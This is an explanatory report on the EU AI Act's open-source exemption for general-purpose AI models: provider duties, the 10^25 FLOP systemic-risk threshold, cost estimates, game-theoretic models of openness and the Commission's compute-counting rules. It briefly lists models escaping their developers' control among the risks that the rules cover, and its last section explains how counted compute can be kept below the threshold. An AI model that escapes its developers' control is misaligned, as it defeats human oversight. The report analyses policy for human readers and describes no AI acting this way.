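# How the EU AI Act's open-source exemption affects what developers train, license and release

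## What the exemption gives and where it ends

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning products such as software that screens job applicants, with stricter rules for riskier uses. One chapter covers the models those products are built on. The European Commission, the EU's executive, did not include this chapter in its 2021 proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added it during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service.

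The Act's chapter on models exempts developers who publish a model under an open licence from some of the paperwork required of other developers. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, those classed as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. Developers who want to publish a model therefore have a legal reason to consider both its licence and the size of its training run.

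### Who owes duties, and for which models

The duties fall on the "provider". *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a guide from Linux Foundation Europe, quotes the legal definition of a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. This includes developers who give their models away, and the Act covers companies anywhere in the world that put models on the EU market.

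The term "placing on the market" is also broad. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules applies it to the first time a model is made available in the EU through any channel, including a download, a cloud service, an app that contains the model, or an API (an interface through which other software calls the model). The FAQ also applies it to internal use if the company relies on the model to provide a service to others or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU.

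A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks. Because that is hard to measure, the Commission uses a rough test of whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images from text or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) on a large dataset takes about that much compute. The test is only indicative, because the rules can exclude a narrow model above the threshold and cover a very versatile one below it. As a rough guide, the open-source exemption mostly applies to models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, a hundredfold range.

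An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Some open-weight models have licences that restrict what users may do with them, and the exemption depends on the licence as well as the released files.

People who adapt someone else's model rarely become providers. The European Commission considers them providers only when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and even then they document only the modification. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own data normally uses far less compute than that.

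### The duties, and the ones that openness removes

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the legal text as of 27 July 2026, lists four main duties for providers of general-purpose AI models:

- Keep technical documentation covering the model's architecture, training, testing, data, compute and energy use. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask for it at any time.
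- Give information to downstream developers, meaning companies that want to build the model into their own products. It has to cover what the model can and cannot do and how to integrate it.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting opt-outs by rights holders who do not want their works mined.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

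Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they release the model there. In the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the representative must check that the provider has drawn up its documentation, keep a copy for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

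The open-source exemption frees providers from having to prepare technical documentation, give information to downstream developers and appoint an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. In the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, the legislators explain that they kept these two duties because publishing a model openly does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. Anyone who inspects the published weights cannot read the training set from them. Providers of exempt models must also cooperate with the authorities.

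| Duty | Closed model, or open-weight model that fails the conditions | Open model that meets the conditions | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative (non-EU providers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
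| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The licence may require credit to the original developer and the same or comparable terms on copies, but it cannot, for instance, ban commercial use. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it, but can keep the training data and training code private. Finally, the provider must not monetise the model. This condition is not in Article 53, but the European Commission treats it as a firm requirement. It comes from Recital 103 of the preamble, under which components offered for a price or otherwise monetised should not benefit from the exemption. Osborne points out that hosting a model on an open repository does not in itself amount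 to monetisation.

### Where the relief ends

Both exemption clauses, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), exclude systemic-risk models. There is more than one way for a model to become one.

Models are usually classed as posing systemic risk through a presumption based on training compute. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission understands as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties stop applying when it informs the provider. If the Commission rejects it, it regards the duties as having applied since the model crossed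 the threshold, so a provider that waits for the answer before starting work on them risks having been in breach since then.

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP avoids the presumption, but it can still lose the exemption if the Commission designates it. The Commission may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The test is whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

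Whichever way a model gets there, an open licence is no defence. The provider owes everything in Articles 53 and 54, plus four further duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
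- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Crossing the systemic-risk threshold adds more duties for providers of exempt open models than for providers of closed ones. Both take on the four Article 55 duties. The open provider also loses its exemption, so it must at the same time document the model, give information to downstream providers and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative.

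The law states most of these duties briefly, and the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 gives the detail. Providers can sign the Code and use it to show compliance, or they can show compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission then assesses. Providers without a systemic-risk model can limit themselves to the parts that concern Article 53, which for an exempt open model leaves little besides copyright. Only harmonised standards, the EU's official technical norms, create a legal presumption of conformity, so signing the Code is not a safe harbour in the strict sense. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

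For systemic-risk models, the Code's commitments extend well into a company's internal management. Under Commitment 8, providers allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), give the people who hold them enough money, staff, information and compute, and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a full report on interpreting this one commitment and includes a detailed checklist for its first part. A small team that publishes weights may have none of these roles, though a large laboratory probably has most of them already.

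### Dates, fines and early enforcement

Providers have had to meet these duties since 2 August 2025 for models placed on the EU market from that date. For models already on the market by then, they have until 2 August 2027. During the first year the Commission could not fine model providers, and it promised to treat signatories who had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

That period ended on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company for refusing a request for information.

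The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He writes that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk, drafted the documentation and appointed a representative. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55.

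Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter of November 2026 in which The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including those about compute. This matters for the 10^25 threshold because usually only the developer has the full records of a training run.

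### Has anything moved by December 2026?

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when technological progress makes that necessary. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that does not require repeating the full legislative process.

Pressure to use this power goes back at least to mid-2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026 an internal Commission list of priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same list lowered the priority of work on the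 criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. For comparison, Osborne cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 25 models worldwide above the threshold in February 2025.

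The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, left the 10^25 figure unchanged, and both exemption clauses are intact in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and changed who assesses codes of practice. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

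The European Commission's interpretation has also been stable. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) set out how it reads "provider", the 10^23 test and the licence conditions. In May 2026 its website still offered only that version. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. But they matter a great deal in practice because the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

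As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP and the exemption has the same scope as in 2024. No known delegated act or revised guidelines change either. But developers planning training runs for 2027 can be less sure that the threshold will stay the same, because two large member states have been asking for a higher one.

### Three choices the rules might affect

The first decision is how much compute to use in training. An open developer whose next model would use slightly more than 10^25 FLOP could avoid a good deal of work by staying slightly below that threshold.

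A developer that has already decided to publish the weights of a model below the systemic-risk threshold can avoid up to three duties by removing licence restrictions on use and not charging for the model. Above the threshold, the same choices do not exempt it from any duties under these articles.

The last choice is whether to release a model, and where. Keeping the weights private does not lift any duty as long as customers in the EU can use the model through an API. To avoid the duties altogether, a developer would have to keep the model off the EU market, and even that may be hard. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models a company never releases publicly.

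## What the exemption is worth to a developer

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it costs to comply with the final text of Articles 53 to 55. The nearest estimate dates from December 2023, when legislators were still negotiating, and the figures that researchers quote most often are for another part of the Act. These figures are good enough for order-of-magnitude estimates. The paperwork that an open licence removes probably costs tens of thousands of euros per model, or at most a few hundred thousand. The duties that begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute cost roughly a million euros, and closed developers pay most of that too.

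### Where the published figures come from

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes ways firms might sidestep the Act while obeying its letter. It argues that firms have a motive to do so because bringing some AI systems and models into compliance could cost as much as €400,000, and the Act could add as much as 17% to development costs. Both numbers seem to come from estimates for high-risk AI systems, and neither describes general-purpose models.

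Yew and colleagues cite *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) for the 17%. It is a post by CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on a cost study for the European Commission in late 2020, before the Act had a chapter on models. CEPS wrote the post to complain that the number was being misused. Another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, had apparently applied the 17% to all AI investment and arrived at a cost of more than €30 billion. CEPS replied that the figure covers only high-risk systems, which its study took to be a tenth of all AI systems. Even for high-risk systems, the figure applies in full only to companies that meet none of the requirements in their normal business.

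The €400,000 figure very probably comes from the same dispute, although Yew and colleagues cite two references for it and one, apparently by mistake, is the EU's regulation on medical devices. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system (a company's written procedures for checking its own work) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS suspects that the Center for Data Innovation simply added €330,000 and €71,400. The proposed Act required only providers of high-risk AI systems to have such a system. The maximum penalty that Yew and colleagues mention, €35 million or 7% of global revenue, is also more than twice the maximum for model providers.

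The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) does deal with models. The Future Society, a nonprofit that was arguing for stricter rules at the time, priced Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft. That article would have put broad duties on every foundation model, including openly licensed ones. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the estimate has three parts:

- Internal evaluation, about €483,000. This assumes five extra staff at San Francisco salaries for four months.
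- External evaluation, about €138,000. This allows for an even chance that the model fails the first time and needs a second evaluation.
- Documentation and quality management, €360,000 whatever the size of the model. The Future Society took both prices from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment: up to €30,000 for documentation and €330,000 for quality management.

The last item therefore relies on the same older estimates for high-risk systems. The items total about €981,000, which The Future Society presents as 0.42% of a €234 million total investment. The share is 1.34% for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and 0.07% for one trained with 10^26.

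Those percentages look small partly because the investment figure includes buying the chips outright and a year's pay for a staff about half the size of OpenAI's in 2022. The European Commission, citing Epoch AI, says a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. The same €981,000 is about 1% to 5% of a training run that costs €20 million to €100 million.

### What an open licence saves

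Below 10^25 FLOP, a qualifying licence removes three duties, and The Future Society's estimate covers the cost of only part of them. If documentation for a model costs about as much as documentation for a high-risk system, the saving is €20,000 to €30,000. Not having to provide information to downstream developers would add to the saving, though much of that information overlaps with the documentation. The third duty is to appoint an EU representative, a service that law firms sell, but there seems to be no published estimate of its cost. A generous upper bound on the total saving is the whole €360,000, which assumes that a closed developer needs a full quality management system to keep its documentation in order, although the final Act does not require one for these models.

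An American estimate is of a similar order of magnitude. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed for developers of advanced models. The department expected the rule to take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the rate that economists working for California used for lawyers, each company would spend about $33,500 a year. Industry groups objected that the estimate was far too low, and one chief executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year, around twenty times as much. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review of official paperwork estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. An estimate of €30,000 for model documentation could therefore easily be wrong by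 a factor of ten.

The exemption also removes some of the risk of a fine, since a developer cannot breach a duty it does not owe. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, counts potential fines along with compliance costs in arguing that the Act burdens American firms disproportionately and could deter investment. A one-in-a-hundred chance of the maximum €15 million fine has an expected cost of €150,000, several times the cost of documentation, but a first lapse in paperwork seems unlikely to attract the maximum.

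The saving matters most to the smallest developers. If training costs rise in proportion to compute, a run at 10^23 FLOP costs about a hundredth as much as one at 10^25, or hundreds of thousands of euros. Documentation at €30,000 would then equal between 3% and 15% of the training bill. That is a significant expense for a university group or a start-up, which would also have to find someone to do the work. For a company training at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the expense would be negligible.

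A provider gets the saving only if it does not monetise the model. A company that sells commercial licences to its weights would have to give up that income to qualify, and a handful of corporate customers would probably pay more than the exemption is worth. The exemption is therefore most attractive to developers that had no plans to charge for the model.

### The jump at 10^25 FLOP

The next table applies The Future Society's cost figures to the final Act, for a model close to the threshold. It uses the quality management figure as a rough estimate of the cost of the internal organisation that the Code of Practice expects of systemic-risk providers.

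| Item | Exempt open model below the threshold | Any other model below it | Any model above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | €0 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Internal evaluation | €0 | €0 | €483,000 |
| External evaluation | €0 | €0 | €138,000 |
| Quality management | €0 | €0 | €330,000 |
| Total | €0 | €30,000 | €981,000 |

Choosing a qualifying licence saves €30,000 in this table. Crossing the threshold costs an open developer €981,000 and a closed one €951,000, or 97% as much. These differences depend on how quality management is treated. If closed developers below the threshold need the full €360,000 for their paperwork, the licence saves them that much, and crossing costs them €621,000, or 63% of what it costs an open developer. In both cases, crossing the threshold changes a developer's costs more than the licence does.

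The true increase could well be larger, because The Future Society priced only evaluations, documentation and quality management. It called its figures an upper bound because the Parliament's draft was the strictest text under negotiation. But Article 55 also requires incident reporting and protection against cyberattack, and the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers risk assessment, mitigation and reporting throughout a model's life, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Nobody knew in 2023 how detailed the Code would be.

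Some companies face less than the full extra cost because they do much of this work anyway. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published policies for managing severe risks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Large developers also have legal duties outside the EU. METR notes that the Code and California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control, while the Code also covers harmful manipulation. New York's RAISE Act will add another set of rules at the start of 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. None of the twelve companies is based in the EU or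 China, so a European or Chinese developer of open models may have to do more of this work from scratch than its American competitors.

A jump of about €1 million should change the size of a training run only if the developer was planning to go slightly over the threshold. For a rough estimate of how slightly, suppose that each doubling of compute adds the same amount to a model's value and that the developer has already picked the most profitable size. If 10^25 FLOP costs C and the planned run is x times that size, stopping at the threshold reduces profit by C(x ln x − x + 1). With The Future Society's hardware and energy costs, C is €193 million, and stopping pays only if the planned run was less than about 10% over the threshold. With C at €50 million, closer to the Commission's figure, the limit is about 20%. A €5 million jump would raise these limits to about 24% and 48%.

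A developer planning to use three times the threshold would lose about €65 million by stopping at the threshold if C is €50 million, and about €250 million if C is €193 million. On financial grounds alone, developers therefore have a reason to trim a run that would end near the threshold, but little reason to give up a much larger model. Closed developers have nearly the same financial incentive as open ones.

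### A formal model of the choice to open

Cost estimates leave out what a developer gains or loses from openness itself. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, put the two together in a game between a "generalist", who has built a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", who adapts it to a particular field. They had exemptions like the EU's in mind. The game has these ingredients:

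- ω is how open the model is, from 0 (not released) to 1 (everything public, no restrictions on use).
- θ is the openness at which the law counts a model as open source.
- p is what the generalist pays if ω is below θ.
- ε is the reputational gain from openness.
- δ is the generalist's share of revenue when the model is closed.
- c is the cost of running the model, per unit of performance.
- α0 is the performance of the base model, and α1 its performance after the specialist has improved it.

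Qiu and colleagues mostly call p a penalty, but in the EU's case it is the cost of the duties a developer must meet if it doesn't qualify for the exemption, so a closed developer that pays it is obeying the law.

The regulator announces θ and p before play begins. The generalist and specialist first bargain over δ. The generalist then picks ω, and finally the specialist decides how much to invest in improving the model. Revenue equals the model's final performance, α1. The generalist's payoff is

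U_G = [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α1 − α0ω − cα1(1 − ω) − p·1[ω < θ]

The first term is income, which comes more from reputation the more open the model is and more from paying customers the more closed it is. The second is the cost of releasing the model, which in the paper includes writing documentation and managing safety risks. This cost rises with both openness and performance. The third is the cost of hosting, which falls as users host the model themselves. The last term equals p when the model is less open than θ and zero otherwise.

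The specialist's payoff is

U_D = [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α1 − (α1 − α0)²/ω − cα1ω

The specialist's cost of improving the model rises with the size of the improvement and falls as the model becomes more open. If the model is fully closed, the cost is infinite, so the specialist leaves performance at its starting level, α0.

Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards. Setting the derivative of U_D with respect to α1 to zero gives the specialist's best response:

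α1 = α0 + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2

They add that the specialist takes part only if ω ≤ (1 − δ)/(c − δ). This condition matters only when c is larger than δ. In the example further down, running costs are below the generalist's revenue share, so the specialist always takes part.

Their Proposition 3 then gives the point at which the generalist is indifferent between closing the model and opening it just enough to qualify. The generalist closes it if

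p < θ(δ + α0/α1 − ε − c)α1

The right-hand side is the net cost of opening a model, which is lost revenue plus the expense of release, minus the gain in reputation and the saving on hosting. A more demanding definition of open source (a higher θ) therefore needs a larger p to be effective.

### Loss, shared gain or transfer

Regulation in this model has one of three results, depending on the parameters. If p is too low for the definition of openness, the generalist stays closed and pays. Nobody gains, and the specialist loses too, because the generalist bargains for a larger share of revenue to cover the cost. If p and θ are both very high, the generalist withdraws the model.

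When the base model is weak, both players can gain from regulation. Qiu and colleagues give an example with α0 = 0.1, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. Without regulation, the generalist keeps the model closed, and each player earns about 0.048. With θ = 0.6 and p = 0.05, the generalist opens the model to 0.6, and the specialist improves it from 0.1 to about 0.27. The generalist then earns 0.058 and the specialist 0.109. The generalist would not have opened the model voluntarily. It gains because the regulation changes the bargain, raising its share δ of the remaining closed revenue from 0.53 to 0.97.

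When the base model is strong, regulation can at best shift earnings from the generalist to the specialist. In that case, openness and final performance rise, but the generalist earns less than it would without the rule. Qiu and colleagues compare this with Meta's release of the Llama models, which let others build on the free weights while Meta gave up licensing revenue.

### A worked example

This example uses δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15, c = 0.01 and θ = 0.5 to show what p has to achieve. It holds δ fixed, although in the paper the players bargain over it. If the generalist opens the model to 0.5, the best-response formula gives an improvement of 0.5 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.005)/2 = 0.186, whatever the base performance.

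With a weak base model (α0 = 0.1), final performance is 0.286. If the generalist releases the model openly, it earns 0.325 × 0.286 = 0.093 in revenue and reputation, and keeps about 0.042 after paying 0.05 for release and 0.001 for hosting. If it keeps the model closed, it earns 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049, minus p. Open release is therefore the better choice for the generalist once p exceeds about 0.007.

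With a strong base model (α0 = 1), the release cost rises to 0.5 and opening yields about −0.12. Staying closed yields 0.49 − p. No value of p makes opening worthwhile, and once p exceeds 0.49 the generalist does better by withdrawing. The same calculation for values in between gives this pattern:

| Base performance α0 | Payoff if open | Payoff if closed, before p | Smallest p that leads to opening |
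|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.074 |
| 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
| 1 | −0.120 | 0.490 | none; withdraws above 0.49 |

From about α0 = 0.33 upwards, opening loses money and p can only drive the model off the market.

For the weak model, with α1 = 0.286, the formula in Proposition 3 puts the indifference point at 0.099, while the payoff functions put it at 0.007. The formula uses the same α1 for the open and closed cases, so it ignores that the specialist improves the model only if it is open. Allowing for that improvement lowers the required p by 0.49 × 0.186 = 0.091, which accounts for the whole difference. The payoff functions are the safer guide here, and they imply that the developer of a weak model needs much less incentive to open it than the formula suggests.

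The result for the strong model depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that δ, the generalist's share, is fixed at 0.5. If it were 1, opening the model would yield about 0.14, and a p above roughly 0.85 would be enough for the developer to open it. The second is the release cost of α0ω. Without it, opening the model would yield 0.38, and a p of 0.11 would be enough. Uploading a file costs very little, so the release cost has to represent safety work or other burdens that grow with the AI model's capability. Qiu and colleagues do not settle empirically whether those burdens are as large as their model assumes.

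The strictness of the definition also matters. With θ = 0.2 instead of 0.5, the strong model yields about 0.25 when open, so a p above 0.24 is enough. The specialist's payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.62, while the generalist's falls by half. This is the transfer case with δ held fixed.

The example also allows a rough comparison with the cost estimates. For the weak model, the exemption tips the decision only if p is at least about 15% of what the generalist would earn by staying closed (0.0074 out of 0.049). If p is €30,000, the model would have to earn less than about €200,000 closed. If p is €360,000, the limit is about €2.4 million. These parameters are illustrative, so the exact limits mean little, but the pattern fits the cost estimates. The exemption can change the decision of developers who were already close to opening a model, but it is far too small to do so for one with a lucrative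 closed model.

### What happens above the threshold

Qiu and colleagues do not model the compute threshold, but their equations imply that above it, the generalist opens its model only if it would have done so without regulation. Above 10^25 FLOP, developers have the same duties for open and closed models. The generalist therefore incurs a cost P whichever it chooses, and the last term of its payoff becomes −P instead of −p·1[ω < θ]. Because P is the same for both choices, it does not affect which one the generalist prefers.

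In the worked example, the weak model then stays closed, because closed release earns 0.049 − P and open release earns only 0.042 − P. If P exceeds 0.049, both options lose money and the generalist doesn't release the model at all. Above the threshold, the Act's duties therefore make release less profitable by the same amount whether the model is open or closed.

The same duties may cost open and closed developers different amounts, however. Mitigating risk is probably harder for open developers, because they cannot take back published weights, whereas a company that hosts its model can filter requests and watch for misuse. On the other hand, open developers have little reason to guard weights against theft once they have published them. Any difference in overall cost would push developers towards the cheaper route, but nobody seems to have measured it.

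An open developer that crosses the threshold therefore loses the exemption's small benefit just as its costs jump. It will probably keep releasing openly if its main reason was reputation or strategy, but close the model if the exemption was what tipped the decision.

### How far to trust the model

Several simplifications limit how well the game applies to the Act. It has two players, so no competing developer can win customers by being more open. It measures openness on a single scale, whereas the EU's test considers the licence, the weights, the published information and monetisation separately. A model with freely downloadable weights and a ban on commercial use might score quite high on the scale and still fail the test. Base performance is fixed before the game begins, so the generalist cannot choose to train a smaller model. The payoffs also leave out harm to third parties. Qiu and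 colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would have to weigh safety risks, and that firms may aim for a legal threshold even when little money depends on it.

As evidence, the paper shows that stronger models tend to be less open. Among 15 models ranked by users' votes, Pythia scored 893 and had no closed components, while Gemini scored 1380 and had 92% of its components closed. The pattern fits the theory, but the data are limited, and a second data set labels Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 72B as closed although anyone can download their weights. More importantly for the EU, the paper's theoretical model predicts the same pattern with p set to zero, so developers keeping their best models closed is not by itself evidence that the Act caused them to do so.

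*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the competition that Qiu and colleagues leave out. In its two-period model, revised in November 2026, an established developer sets a licence fee and a level of openness for its foundation model, and a second company, the deployer, builds a product on it. A rival developer appears in the second period. Openness makes the first foundation model easier to adapt, but it also makes it easier for the deployer to switch to the rival. The deployer has a reason to stay because it cannot fully transfer the experience it gained with the first foundation model.

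The best strategy depends on how valuable this experience is. If it is worth little, the developer opens the model fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. If it is worth more, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness to keep the deployer. If it is worth a great deal, it will keep the deployer from leaving, so the developer charges a low fee and opens the model more, though still not fully.

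Xu and colleagues find that in this last case, a legal requirement to be fully open can leave society worse off. Full openness makes the rival so attractive that the developer gives up on keeping its customer and raises the fee at once. The deployer then adapts the model less. They call this an "openness trap", and it can disappear if the deployer can carry its experience over to another model.

The EU rewards openness without requiring it, so developers can avoid the trap by declining the exemption. Xu and colleagues' argument suggests that many would. For a developer trying to keep its customers, publishing more than it wants to helps its rivals for years. Without the exemption, it must prepare documentation for the AI Office and downstream developers, but it doesn't have to publish it. Spending a few tens of thousands of euros on that documentation looks cheap compared with helping rivals.

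*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a related model that includes safety. The model has a regulator, a general-purpose developer and specialists who adapt the developer's technology, and both kinds of company care about performance and safety. Weak safety rules for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe than having no rules. In an example with three specialists, this happens for two of them. Rules that cover the general-purpose developer as well avoid the problem.

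Below 10^25 FLOP, the Act is closer to the first arrangement. Model providers have no duty to evaluate or reduce risks, while companies that build high-risk products have several such duties. This applies to open and closed models alike, so if weak rules do backfire in this part of the market, the cause is the level of the compute threshold, and changing the licence conditions would do little to help.

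## Training below the 10^25 line: what counts and what does not

On cost alone, a developer has reason to trim a training run only if it would end about 10% to 20% over the threshold. That estimate assumes that less counted compute means a weaker model, which is only partly true because the counting rules in an annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines leave out some computation that improves a model. A developer can therefore sometimes lower the official figure without giving up much capability.

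### Two ways to count

Providers may choose their own method of estimating training compute, and the annex describes two. One starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

Developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run in seconds, the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and the share of that peak the chips actually reach. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 10,000 chips. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so using less precise arithmetic does not lower the total.

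The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction (the forward pass) takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about four more. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore used about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

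The European Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design instead, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The parameters a token passes through are its active parameters. The annex has no separate formula for these models, but its general rule is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Parameters that a token skips add no operations, so P should be the number of active parameters.

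Counting only active parameters can greatly raise the number of tokens a model can train on before reaching 10^25 FLOP. A model with 40 billion active parameters uses 6 × 40 billion = 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and reaches 10^25 after about 42 trillion tokens. If the same model had a trillion parameters in total and all of them counted, it would reach 10^25 after about 1.7 trillion tokens. With 100 billion active parameters the limit is about 17 trillion tokens, and with 300 billion it is under 6 trillion.

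### What goes into the total

The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. Only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts toward the 10^23 test of whether a model is general-purpose. For the 10^25 threshold, providers should generally include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The annex gives examples of compute that does and does not count.

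| Counts towards 10^25 | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Exploratory research that only teaches the developer's staff something |
| Fine-tuning and any other updates to the parameters | Failed experiments in generating synthetic data |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training the parent model in distillation |
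| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| | Recomputing intermediate results to save memory |

Some of these distinctions are hard to draw. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10, but if it abandons the whole batch as a failed experiment, none of that compute counts. A developer that tries several ways of generating data and keeps a little from each could probably argue for either treatment.

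Reusing weights and distilling are also counted very differently. Suppose a company wants to make a smaller model from a large one it owns. If it cuts the large network down and continues training what remains, it apparently has to count the compute that went into the existing weights. If it instead trains a new network on the large model's outputs, it can leave out all the compute used to train the large model, even though the resulting model might perform about as well.

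### An example with a teacher model

Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If 5 trillion of those tokens come from a larger "teacher" model with 300 billion parameters, generating them adds 2 × 300 billion × 5 trillion = 3 × 10^24 FLOP, because generating text needs only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token.

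| Source of the 5 trillion tokens | Training the student | Generating data | Counted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 7.2 × 10^24 | 0 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Teacher's output, all kept, private | 7.2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Teacher's output, half discarded, private | 7.2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.32 × 10^25 |
| Teacher's output, published | 7.2 × 10^24 | 0 | 7.2 × 10^24 |

The teacher's training does not count in any of these cases. If the teacher is a dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much as the student's training and the private data together.

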